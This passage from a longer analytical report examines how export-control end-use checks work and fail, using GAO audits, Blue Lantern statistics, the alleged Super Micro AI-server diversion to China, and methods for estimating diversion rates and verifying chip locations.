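Much of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces do the inventories themselves. Every quarter they sent US officials an inventory that included the serial numbers of weapons they had fired or lost. The officials updated the database and took those weapons off the overdue list, so a weapon could stop being overdue without any American having seen it in Ukraine.

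Self-reporting is weaker evidence than a visit, and some of the early reports were wrong. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, then later reported that it still had them. The Americans caught these mistakes by comparing one report with the next, which they could not have done with a single inspection. Other gaps are probably permanent. Many missiles that arrived in 2022 never appeared in any inventory, and the auditors think Ukraine probably fired many of them before it began recording serial numbers.

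The count also missed weapons that had never entered the database. With US permission, other countries gave Ukraine American-made weapons from their own stocks, but the State and Defense Departments had no agreement to inform the American office in Ukraine about these transfers. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that 30 percent of the items had no inventory data. Officials discovered some of them only because Ukraine's reports included serial numbers that were missing from the American database.

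## What an inspection can establish on site

An inspector on a post-shipment verification usually has an invoice, a list of serial numbers and a few hours. He needs the host government to let him in and the company to show him around. Under those conditions, someone who has had time to prepare can mislead him even about whether the goods are there.

### What the officer looks for

In a January 2004 study, GAO described the guidelines that the Commerce Department gave its inspectors. The inspectors had to visit the company in person, and their most important job was to inspect the goods, or the records of what had happened to the goods. They also had to decide whether they could account for the entire shipment, whether the company was using the equipment as the licence stated, whether anything looked improper, and whether the company's answers were evasive.

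Suppose the pump factory in Malaysia had bought four milling machines instead of one. The officer gets the four serial numbers from the manufacturer and checks them against the plates on the factory floor. Three match. The manager says the fourth machine is at a sister plant 300 kilometres away and offers to get him a photograph. The officer should decline, because a photograph of a serial number plate shows only where the plate is. He can drive to the sister plant or report that he found three of the four machines.

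The officer then asks how the machines are used, including how many impellers the factory makes in a month, from what metal, and for whom. Someone who runs the machines will know the first two answers without looking them up, and the officer can compare them with the metal in the storeroom. A vague answer is a reason to ask more, but it isn't proof of anything, because the manager may be protecting his customers' names or may not run the machines himself.

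Finally, US agencies can attach restrictions, called licence conditions, when they approve an export. GAO counted 54 standard conditions, including bans on military users and on connecting a computer to a wide-area network. Agencies can also write a condition for a single sale, such as that a chemical be used only in medicines. An officer can at least see whether a computer has a network cable plugged in that day, but nothing in the room would show whether the military uses it.

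### The 428 verifications that GAO reviewed

GAO did the study for Senator Jon Kyl, who was concerned about checks in countries such as China and India. It classed 14 countries as "countries of concern" because they appeared on at least five of 12 US government lists. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for exports to these countries and completed 428 verifications, equal to about 6 percent of the licences.

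The staff read the trip reports and cables for all 428 visits, which took place in eight of the countries. They sent a questionnaire to the 35 agents who had made such visits and still worked in the field, and 26 replied. They watched one team at work in Russia and spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

Inspectors had rated about 351 of the visits (82 percent) favorable. A favorable rating was supposed to mean that the item was at the location on the licence and was being used as stated. The trip reports showed that inspectors often had not seen enough to know this.

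In 104 of the cases GAO counted, inspectors went to the importer's office and not to the company using the item, and they rated 57 of those visits favorable. One Indian importer had sold thermal cameras to other Indian firms, and the inspectors had to take its word that those firms were complying. In 62 cases, inspectors gave a favorable rating although no agent had seen the item. When agents visited a Russian company in January 2003, after the period GAO counted, all but one of the thermal cameras were with sales staff around the country. The agents talked to company officials and rated the check favorable.

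GAO did not report how many of the 57 are also among the 62. The share of favorable ratings that involved an unseen item or an unvisited user could therefore be anywhere from about 18 percent, if all 57 are, to about 34 percent, if none are.

Inspectors seem to have known that a visit to an importer was weaker evidence, since they rated 55 percent of those visits "favorable," against about 90 percent of the others. But they used the same word for both kinds of visit, so a licensing officer who later read the file could not tell from the rating whether anyone had looked at the machine.

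Some items went unseen for innocent reasons. A factory may have used up a chemical or built a component into something larger, so that it could no longer be inspected. An inspector could still have asked for production records and based the rating on those, or reported that he could not complete the check.

### Conditions that nobody mentioned

Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that US officials had never asked them about the licence conditions or tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the licence. Another 13 said they knew the conditions but had nothing in writing. When GAO asked one Indian company for its copy, the company produced the sales contract because it thought "conditions" meant the terms of payment.

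These 25 companies were not a random sample, and their staff may have forgotten a question they were asked during a visit months earlier. The missing paperwork is less open to doubt. Commerce required exporters to tell their customers about the conditions but did not require them to do so in writing, so a customer could break a condition without ever having read it.

This was a serious gap because 99 percent of the licences for countries of concern carried conditions, which officials attached to settle worries that might otherwise have led to a refusal. If no one checked whether the conditions were met, those worries remained.

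Even a willing inspector might not have known what to look for. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered the questionnaire had received no training in the fields that accounted for 89 percent of the checks, including electronics, telecommunications and information security. About two-thirds said compliance was easy to assess for computers and machine tools, but about three-quarters said it was difficult for toxic chemicals, pathogens and information systems. The last category includes software, which of these items is the most similar to an AI model.

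Expertise helped when Commerce supplied it. In February 2003, it assembled a team of engineers to check chip-making tools in China. They spent a day learning how the tools worked and how someone might misuse them, then examined the equipment and concluded that the company had kept to the conditions. That October, Commerce announced one-day training for all its travelling inspectors, and two agents had taken it by December.

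### Commerce's reply

Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a verification. They could not easily confirm this, because their database did not record how investigations started and they would have had to search the files by hand. Still, if verifications had regularly led to prosecutions, officials would probably have remembered one.

Poor inspections are not the only reason for this. Commerce's special agents can make arrests in the United States, but they are not allowed to investigate during a verification abroad. An unfavorable rating was also only a lead. A senior Commerce official described it as the opinion of two people, whereas several agencies have to agree on a licence.

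The Commerce Department generally accepted GAO's three recommendations: train inspectors better, make sure they assess license conditions, and have exporters give end users those conditions in writing. It rejected the conclusion that verifications provide only limited assurance. It said GAO had overestimated the visits' role in enforcement, underrated their value for later licensing decisions, and judged them in isolation from the department's other work.

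GAO responded by citing Commerce's own guidance from June 2000, which described verifications as the "first line of defense" against illegal transfers after export. GAO agreed that verifications should not be judged alone, but pointed out that Commerce officials had ranked them below tips from industry and information from other agencies. GAO's argument is stronger because Commerce had described verifications as both its main protection and a minor tool, when either claim alone would have been reasonable.

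Commerce has posted more officers abroad since 2003, when it had enforcement attachés only in China and the United Arab Emirates. The 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus found that ratings with too little evidence are still a problem.

### Getting permission to look

American inspectors have no right to enter a factory in another country. In 2003 the four places GAO visited treated them differently. Hong Kong and Russia did not require notice of a check, although Russian government bodies sometimes wanted advance clearance. India had refused access to some sites, but in May 2003 it let agents into every facility they asked to see. China required the US Commerce Department to follow a set protocol and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year.

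China had first agreed to such visits in 1998. Its trade ministry arranged them and its officials accompanied the inspectors, so Beijing could decide which visits went ahead and when. In September 2003 a Chinese official told GAO that a new arrangement then being negotiated would widen the range of items open to checks. The two governments concluded it by an exchange of letters in April 2004, but visits still depended on the Chinese ministry's cooperation.

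A host government can easily block a check by delaying it instead of refusing it. The United States had few ways to respond until October 2022, when BIS announced a policy with two deadlines. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the foreign company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much more restrictive Entity List.

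The policy penalizes the company for its government's delay, in the hope that the company will complain to its government. This is unfair to an honest firm whose ministry is in a dispute with Washington. The policy got results at first. In December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian companies from it to the Entity List because Moscow was still blocking visits.

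The number of verifications BIS selected in China and Hong Kong also nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the announcement. But China dropped its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the policy can't account for the whole increase.

The weeks a ministry takes to arrange a visit also give the company more warning. An honest company can use the time to find its invoices, but a dishonest one can use it to borrow a machine or build a replica.

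### Consent in the certificate

Before they license a sale of certain weapons, Switzerland and Germany ask the buyer to sign a certificate that permits later inspections. The buyer has a reason to agree because it still wants the goods, and refusing an inspection later would break a written promise.

Switzerland adopted this approach in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. An inspection in Lebanon in 2018 produced an unusually clear result. Swiss officials could find only nine of the 40 assault rifles and submachine guns that Switzerland had supplied in 2016. Switzerland then stopped approving exports of war material to Lebanon.

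Germany announced its own inspections in 2015 and made the first in India in 2017. Its early visits found the weapons where they were supposed to be.

Neither record is good evidence of how common diversion is, because both countries make only a handful of visits a year and announce them in advance. The Swiss visit to Lebanon is still an example of a good check. The inspectors had a complete list of the weapons and a right to see each one, so the buyer had to produce all 40 guns. The American inspectors in Russia also had a list of cameras, but they accepted an explanation instead of insisting on seeing each camera.

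A promise in a certificate still depends on the exporter's willingness to act when someone breaks it. Switzerland had little to lose by cutting off a small customer, but a country that sells fighter jets to an ally might find it harder to stop sales over 31 missing rifles. The right to inspect also covers only weapons sold since the clause was introduced, so it can't be used to check older stocks.

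Commercial buyers of dual-use goods could sign the same clause. This would be a modest change for AI chips, because the seller already collects attestations from the buyer and the data centre.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The most elaborate known attempt to deceive an inspector is the one prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they call a broker and "fixer."

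The scheme alleged in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* depended on a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1. In 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro shipped them to Taiwan and then on to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. At least $510 million of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

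According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarizes the indictment, Super Micro's own compliance staff were suspicious, and they put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for what it was buying.

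In August 2025 the compliance team audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working copies of Super Micro's machines and that the real ones were already in China.

Commerce arranged its own post-shipment verification for December 2025. Shortly beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly took some of the same dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to loosen the serial number stickers and move them around, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes. A surveillance camera recorded them on December 18. Sun then allegedly answered the Commerce officer's questions while posing as an assistant at Company-1's law firm.

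If this is accurate, the conspirators had worked out what an inspector would check and supplied it: boxes of the right kind in the right place, matching serial numbers, and someone to answer questions.

Like a stamped certificate, a sticker with a serial number is weak evidence because someone can attach it to the wrong thing. In one of the US cases that EconoTimes reviews, prosecutors in Houston allege that people at a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from chips and put on labels for a brand that did not exist. Relabeling can make a fake look real or hide a real chip from customs.

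Opening a box and switching on the server would have been a much better test. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, the inspector would have needed to try only one. If real servers were mixed in and only one in 20 was fake, he would have needed to test about 60 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake, and he would have had to choose the boxes himself, at random. Testing that many would take a long day with a power supply and someone who knows the equipment.

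AI servers are expensive and soon outdated, so a company that leaves more than 2,000 in a warehouse needs a good explanation. Running that many would take about 21 megawatts at ten kilowatts each, before cooling. An inspector could have asked which data centre would supply the power, then visited it or called its owner. The false leases were presumably meant to answer the first question, but a call to the owner would have exposed them.

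### What exposed the scheme

When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say what had first made them suspicious or whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer. They credited the FBI, BIS and the Justice Department's national security staff with the investigation, and the evidence they described includes encrypted messages and the camera footage.

Judging by the dates, the inspection was probably not the start of the case. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, three months after the visit, and it covers two years of orders, payments and messages. Investigators may have gone to the warehouse already knowing what they would find. The officer may also have noticed something, or Super Micro's auditors may have already raised the alarm.

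Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His four counts include conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. According to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board, and Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

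Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and got around its compliance controls (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). After an internal investigation, it fired several employees and said its senior management had not known about the conduct (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*).

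A policy brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the indictment a major success for federal law enforcement. The authorities did catch people, but many of Company-1's servers were already in China by then. Two rounds of inspection had not prevented this because both took place after the shipments.

### Asking the chip where it is

Some of these problems go away if the inspector can query the chip directly. In an electronic location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signed number. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server.

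No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the signal and reply together have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by fibre. The true distance is normally shorter still, because cables bend and chips need time to compute.

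A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a smuggler can't speed a reply up. A smuggler can slow one down, though, so a slow reply proves very little.

How useful this is depends on where the server is. Hainan, the nearest part of China where someone might plausibly hide a large data centre, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply would rule out Hainan. Bangkok is about 850 kilometres from China's southern border, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there could come from a chip in China. Officials would need a faster reply, or several servers in different places whose circles of possible locations overlap only outside China.

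Company-1's dummy servers could not have responded to a location check, and its real servers could not have responded as quickly from China as from Malaysia or Singapore. But boxed chips are switched off and can't respond either, so Company-1 could have explained the missing responses by saying that the servers were in storage, as it allegedly told its inspectors. A location check therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond, such as a deadline after which the buyer has to let someone open the box.

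Smugglers could also try to copy the key out of a chip. If they succeeded, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A chip maker can make copying difficult, but a buyer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on servers can also spend a lot on breaking into one.

Even a perfect location check would leave open the harder questions of who is using a chip and for what. A chip that responds promptly from a data centre in Johor may be training a model for a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. Finding that out would require records of the computing itself.

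Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest operator prove that nothing is missing but is of little use against someone like Company-1. Nvidia has also reportedly tightened its checks on servers since the smuggling investigations (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). In late November 2026 it said it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and its board.

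The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make location verification mandatory for advanced chips before export and require sellers to report signs of diversion. Officials still have to send someone to inspect chips that are already abroad without this feature, preferably with the equipment to power them on.

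## Estimating diversion from unfavorable checks

The State Department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 and rated 27 percent of them unfavorable. This is not the share of American defence exports that buyers diverted, because State picks cases that look suspicious, checks many of them before anything ships, and gives the same rating to a smuggler as to a company that never answered its letters. Estimating diversion from these results requires assumptions about how officials chose the cases and how often they misjudged them.

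### Results since 2004

The State Department reports the results to Congress every year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* covers fiscal 2021, and the law firm has also summarized most of the other recent reports.

| Fiscal year | Checks started | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Unfavorable share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 530 | – | 93 | – |
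| 2005 | 562 | – | 80 | – |
| 2006 | 613 | – | 94 | – |
| 2007 | 705 | 634 | 143 | 23% |
| 2018 | 466 | 585 | about 170 | 29% |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 80 or 101 | 44% or 56% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 43 | 24% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | more than 390 | more than 350 | about 95 | 27% |

Officials often close a case in a later year than they open it, so closed cases can outnumber new ones.

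The 2019 figures are uncertain. The summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg first gives the unfavorable share as "more than 40 percent" and later as 101 of 181 cases, or 55.8 percent. If the writer mixed up the favorable and unfavorable cases, 80 were unfavorable, or 44 percent, which would fit the first figure.

The regional rates change too much from year to year to reflect how buyers behave. In East Asia and the Pacific, the unfavorable share rose from 5 percent in 2018 to almost 59 percent in 2019. In sub-Saharan Africa, it fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2025. State started only about three checks in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, so one or two cases can change the rate there sharply.

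The unfavorable rate also depends on the type of goods checked. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report* notes that three of the 36 firearms cases closed in 2022 were unfavorable, or 8 percent, compared with 30 percent of all cases. If the State Department checked more firearms sales, its overall unfavorable rate would probably fall even if buyers behaved the same.

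How cases are selected can also push the unfavorable rate up. When the rate reached a record 23 percent in 2007, the State Department said it had been trying to choose its cases better. It also blamed exporters for not looking into their foreign partners. Both explanations are plausible, and the totals can't show how much each contributed.

### Refusals, paperwork and retransfers

An unfavorable rating covers a wide range of problems. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Compliance Follow-Up Review on Export Controls* (2007) defines it as a finding of derogatory, incomplete or inaccurate information in the licence application, or of a violation of export control policies and procedures. These are the reasons State has given most often in recent years:

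| Reason | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 68 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or unreliable party | 52 | 40 | 21 | 47 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Party missing from the licence | 12 | 22 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 22 | – |
| Order or receipt not confirmed | 54 | 13 | 6 | 7 | – | 10 | 20 |
| Insecure storage | 7 | 1 | 3 | 8 | – | 11 | 5 |
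| Existence of party not confirmed | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 9 |
| Unauthorized reexport or retransfer | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Total of listed reasons | 199 | 86 | 47 | 106 | 61 | 107 | 118 |

The number of reasons does not match the number of unfavorable cases. In 2021 there were 106 reasons for 77 cases, so some cases had more than one. In 2024 there were 107 reasons for 123 cases, so at least 16 cases had a reason that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not list. A dash means that the summary gives no figure, not that the figure is zero. The figures therefore don't show that refusals made up exactly 26 percent of the problems in 2024, but refusals did outnumber unauthorized reexports and retransfers by eight to one.

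A refusal is hard to interpret. A company may ignore the embassy's letter because it has sold its night-vision goggles to a militia, or because it thinks the US government has no right to ask about its customers. Refusals rose from 32 to 55 between 2024 and 2025 while the overall unfavorable rate fell.

Some of the other reasons involve no dishonesty. According to Jensen, who reviewed the reports for fiscal 2009 to 2011, several cases involving unauthorized foreign parties seemed to result from exporters forgetting to list everyone on the application. In 2007 State rated 15 cases unfavorable because a foreign company had ordered more parts than its customer needed at the time. Armed forces in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore regularly bought spare parts through private suppliers, which kept extra stock. Keeping this stock broke the rules and created an opportunity for diversion, but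 was not itself diversion.

Unauthorized reexports and retransfers are the closest match to diversion. In the six years with counts, State found 21 among about 1,770 closed cases, or 1.2 percent. The proportion was similar in 2007, when ten of 634 closed cases involved evidence of diversion or unauthorized reexport. In four other cases, the end use differed from the one on the licence.

The State Department seems to use "diversion" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which includes unauthorized reexports and retransfers. For 2022, it documented three of these but no "potential or actual diversion."

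Counting cases can also exaggerate the number of diverters, because several unfavorable checks may involve the same company. In 2007 State described 13 checks on one Asian-Pacific company that imported lamps for use with night-vision equipment. Ten of the 13 suggested unauthorized retransfers or other illegal activity, and the company later admitted that it had sent items to China and elsewhere.

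Very few unfavorable results lead to an enforcement case. GAO found that the programme made 4,361 checks from fiscal 2013 to 2021 and referred 85 unfavorable ones, about 2 percent of all checks, to State's compliance office. Exporters voluntarily reported 8,547 potential violations to the same office over the same period. State therefore learned of far more problems from these reports than from the checks, although the two numbers cover different kinds of violation, since exporters mostly report their own mistakes.

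### Catching a false buyer before the sale

Many Blue Lantern checks take place before State issues a licence, when the buyer has nothing to divert. In one such case in 2007, an exporter applied to send electronic parts for a ground radar to a Middle Eastern military. A European company involved in the deal said the parts were for a system that manages ship traffic at a port in central Africa. State found the false declaration while the parts were still in the United States.

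The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Export Controls* (2006) separates the two kinds of check for fiscal 2004. In 35 of the 93 unfavorable cases, the supposed end user had not ordered the goods. State discovered 28 of these before issuing a licence, and may have prevented a diversion in each case.

State discovered the other seven false buyers after the goods had left the country, according to the Inspector General. The goods included spare parts for C-130 cargo planes and aircraft gyroscopes. State made 132 post-license checks that year, so about 5 percent of them revealed a false buyer. These seven cases are much better evidence of diversion than the 19 unfavorable post-license checks as a whole, because in each of the seven someone had obtained military goods in another party's name.

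The Inspector General recommended that State set targets and deadlines for reducing and eventually eliminating unfavorable post-license checks. A senior official objected that the number of unfavorable checks was not a relevant measure of success. A year later, the recommendation was the only one of 29 export-control recommendations since 2000 still unresolved.

The official was right to resist that target, because State could most easily reduce unfavorable results by visiting companies it already trusted. The Inspector General still had a good reason to ask for some measure. State can present any result as a success if it credits a high unfavorable rate to good targeting and a low one to good compliance.

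### The list of cases from 2002 to 2004

State's annual reports describe only a few cases in detail. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, used a freedom-of-information request to get a list of every unfavorable result from fiscal 2002 to 2004. The list gives the country and type of goods for each of the 191 cases.

Export Law Blog's *Beware My Power, Blue Lantern's Light!* (2007) counted the cases by country. Malaysia had the most, with 15, followed by Bolivia with 10 and Hong Kong and Singapore with 8 each. Most of the Malaysian cases involved aircraft parts, and the Bolivian ones involved firearms and riot-control agents.

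FAS pointed out that 26 of the 191 cases involved NATO members, and argued that the United States should keep strict controls even on exports to its allies. The list supports the claim that allies are not exempt from problems. But because it leaves out the favorable checks, Malaysia's 15 cases, for example, could have come from 16 checks or from 150, so readers cannot tell from the list how common the problems were.

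The list also does not show what went wrong. Three cases from 2003 involved Pakistan and spare parts for F-16 fighter jets, but FAS could not tell from the list whether the State Department had stopped someone from sending parts to Pakistan illegally or had caught Pakistan's government breaking its promises after delivery. The first would be a success for export controls and the second a failure.

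Even the number of cases is uncertain. FAS counts 83 unfavorable cases for 2004, while the Inspector General counts 93.

### Correcting for mistaken ratings

Officials sometimes rate a diverter favorable and sometimes rate an honest buyer unfavorable, and both mistakes affect the unfavorable rate. If we knew how often each happens, we could use that rate to work out what share of the checked buyers were diverting goods or planning to.

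Suppose State checks 1,000 buyers, 100 of whom are diverters, and rates half of the diverters and a fifth of the honest buyers unfavorable. It would then have unfavorable ratings for 50 diverters and 180 honest buyers. The unfavorable rate would be 23 percent, even though only 10 percent of the buyers are diverters, and more than three-quarters of the unfavorable ratings would be false alarms.

In general, let *u* be the unfavorable rate and *p* the prevalence, meaning the true share of diverters among the checked buyers. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that a check flags a diverter, and *a* the false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags an honest buyer. The unfavorable ratings come from both groups:

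*u* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*u* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the 2025 unfavorable rate of 27 percent, the formula gives these values of *p*:

| | *a* = 5% | *a* = 15% | *a* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 30% | 88% | 80% | 40% |
| *d* = 50% | 49% | 34% | 8% |
| *d* = 80% | 29% | 18% | 4% |

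If checks catch half of all diverters, raising the assumed false-alarm rate from 15 to 25 percent lowers the estimated diversion rate from 34 to 8 percent. Both false-alarm rates are plausible, because honest companies also ignore letters, store goods badly and leave names off forms.

The estimate is least reliable when *d* and *a* are close together, because the rating then does little to separate diverters from honest buyers. With about 350 cases, random variation alone could move the unfavorable rate up or down by nearly five percentage points. At *d* = 50% and *a* = 25%, that could put the estimate anywhere between zero and 27 percent.

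The detection probability also varies from check to check. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, State suspended its routine checks there and asked the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to confirm transactions. An embassy can confirm that its government placed an order, but it is unlikely to discover that a unit near Kharkiv has sold its rifles. In the early 2000s, Commerce inspectors gave favorable ratings to checks in which nobody had seen the goods.

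Another estimate counts only unauthorized reexports and retransfers. False alarms should be rare in this category, so *a* is close to zero and the formula becomes *p* = *u*/*d*. About 38 percent of the checks State started in 2022 took place at least partly before the licence was issued. If that share was typical, the 21 cases came from about 1,100 checks in which a retransfer was possible, or 1.9 percent. The estimate is about 4 percent if checks catch half of all retransfers, and 19 percent if they catch a tenth.

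This estimate is easier to defend than one that treats bad storage as a sign of diversion. It is probably still too low for a given detection rate, because it leaves out every company that refused to cooperate, and some of those had presumably diverted the goods.

State could measure both kinds of mistake. It could send a second team to some companies rated favorable, without telling that team what the first one had found. It could also follow up a sample of unfavorable cases to see how many had an innocent explanation. Neither method would be perfect, since a good enough deception could fool both teams, but even a rough figure for false alarms would rule out many of the possibilities in the table.

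### Exports that nobody checked

All of these estimates apply only to the cases that State checked. Suppose that 34 percent of its 305 checks in fiscal 2022, or about 104, involved a diverter. State authorized roughly 18,000 exports that year, so it left about 17,700 unchecked. The overall diversion rate would be 0.6 percent if none of those involved diversion and 98.9 percent if all of them did.

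Using the lower estimate of 8 percent barely changes this range, which becomes 0.1 to 98.4 percent. Nobody believes that buyers divert nearly all American defence exports, but that belief is based on general knowledge about the buyers, not on the Blue Lantern results. The range is even wider for BIS's checks in China and Hong Kong, where it selected only about one export in 14,600.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how State chooses which exports to check. One possible assumption is that State finds risky exports at least as well as random selection would. The unchecked exports would then be no riskier on average than the checked ones, so the overall rate couldn't be higher than 34 percent.

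If State targets its checks well enough that checked exports are ten times as likely as unchecked ones to involve diversion, then 3.4 percent of the unchecked exports involve diversion, and the overall rate is about 3.9 percent, or 700 exports. If checked exports are 100 times as likely to involve diversion, the overall rate is 0.9 percent, or about 165 exports. The same results are therefore compatible with a few hundred diverted exports or several thousand, depending on how much riskier the checked exports are, which nobody has measured.

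The checked cases are probably riskier than the unchecked ones. An unfamiliar company with an odd shipping route is more likely to divert parts than a NATO air force that has bought the same ones for 30 years. But the warning signs are public, so competent diverters can avoid them, and the cases State never checks may include many of the most competent. BIS would have particular trouble ruling this out because its specialists did not record how they chose which cases to check.

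### What random checks could show

Random checks would solve the selection problem, because the checked exports would resemble the unchecked ones. At BIS's current coverage, though, random checks would be a very poor way to catch a particular smuggler.

Suppose a company diverts 100 shipments to China and BIS checks one in every 14,600 exports, chosen at random. The chance that BIS checks none of the 100 is (1 − 1/14,600)^100, or 99.3 percent. The chance that it checks at least one is therefore about 0.7 percent, and the chance that it discovers the diversion is lower.

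The chance that BIS checks at least one of the company's 100 shipments depends heavily on targeting. If BIS could confine its checks to the riskiest 1 percent of exports, and all 100 shipments were in that group, the chance would rise to about 50 percent. If the company made its shipments look ordinary enough to stay out of that group, the chance would be zero.

Random checks are more useful for estimating how common diversion is. Suppose officials check 300 randomly chosen exports and find no diversion. If they never miss a diversion, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, because at any higher rate they would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. If they catch only half of all diversions, the limit doubles to about 2 percent. When checks like these find no diversion, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of checks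 and then by the detection probability.

A clean result would be more reassuring for a small programme than for a large one. One percent of State's 18,000 authorizations is 180 exports. One percent of the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong that the Commerce Department's auditors counted over five years is more than 93,000, although most of those goods would be harmless wherever they ended up.

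Tax authorities have used random checks in this way for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns as well as those that look suspicious. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, then adjusts the estimate upward for income that its auditors probably missed. US customs officers have also inspected randomly chosen travellers whom they would otherwise have let through, and compared the results with those of their targeted inspections.

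A domestic tax audit costs less than a visit to a factory abroad and does not need a foreign ministry's permission. Most random visits would also be to honest companies. If 1 percent of buyers were diverters and checks caught half of them, 300 visits would expose one or two. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the same visits would also produce unfavorable ratings for about 15 honest companies. Officials running a random programme would need better evidence than an unanswered letter before rating a company unfavorable.

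Agencies can combine the two methods. Suppose officials sort 100,000 exports into 1,000 that look risky and 99,000 that look ordinary, then check 100 from each group at random. They find 20 diversions among the risky exports they checked and one among the ordinary ones.

Each check in the risky group represents ten exports, and each check in the ordinary group represents 990. The correct estimate is therefore (20 × 10) + (1 × 990) = 1,190 diverted exports, or about 1.2 percent, before correcting for diversions the officials missed. Adding the results without these weights would wrongly give 21 in 200, or 10.5 percent.

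Most of the estimated diversions are in the ordinary group, although officials found only one there. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, since finding none or two would have changed it by 990. But a programme that checked only risky exports would have missed the possibility that most diversions are in the ordinary group.

BIS could try this on a small scale by setting aside a tenth of its 1,840 yearly checks, which would allow 920 random checks over five years. If these found nothing and officials missed nothing, BIS could conclude that the diversion rate was below about 0.3 percent in the group of exports it sampled. The main drawback is that it would visit 184 fewer suspicious companies a year.

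### Whether checks deter diversion

A programme that finds very little might still be worthwhile if the fear of a visit deters buyers from diverting goods. The State Department lists deterring diversion among the benefits of Blue Lantern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* credits US export controls with "ensuring" that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern." Neither agency has published a measurement that would support such a claim, and the Super Micro indictment describes large-scale diversion during fiscal 2025.

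The unfavorable rate can't measure deterrence, because it would fall if smugglers gave up, but also if they got better at hiding or if State started choosing safer companies to check. When unfavorable results for night-vision equipment declined in 2007, State suggested that closer scrutiny of licences, tougher conditions and the penalties against the manufacturer ITT might have been responsible. That may be right, but State had no comparison group of products that had not received the extra attention. In the same year, State was disappointed that well-publicized enforcement cases had not reduced unfavorable results overall.

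Voluntary disclosures are just as ambiguous. They fell from 1,936 in fiscal 2013 to 601 in fiscal 2021. Exporters may have become more careful or less willing to disclose violations. The government also moved many items from State's control to BIS's during those years, which would have reduced the number of violations to report.

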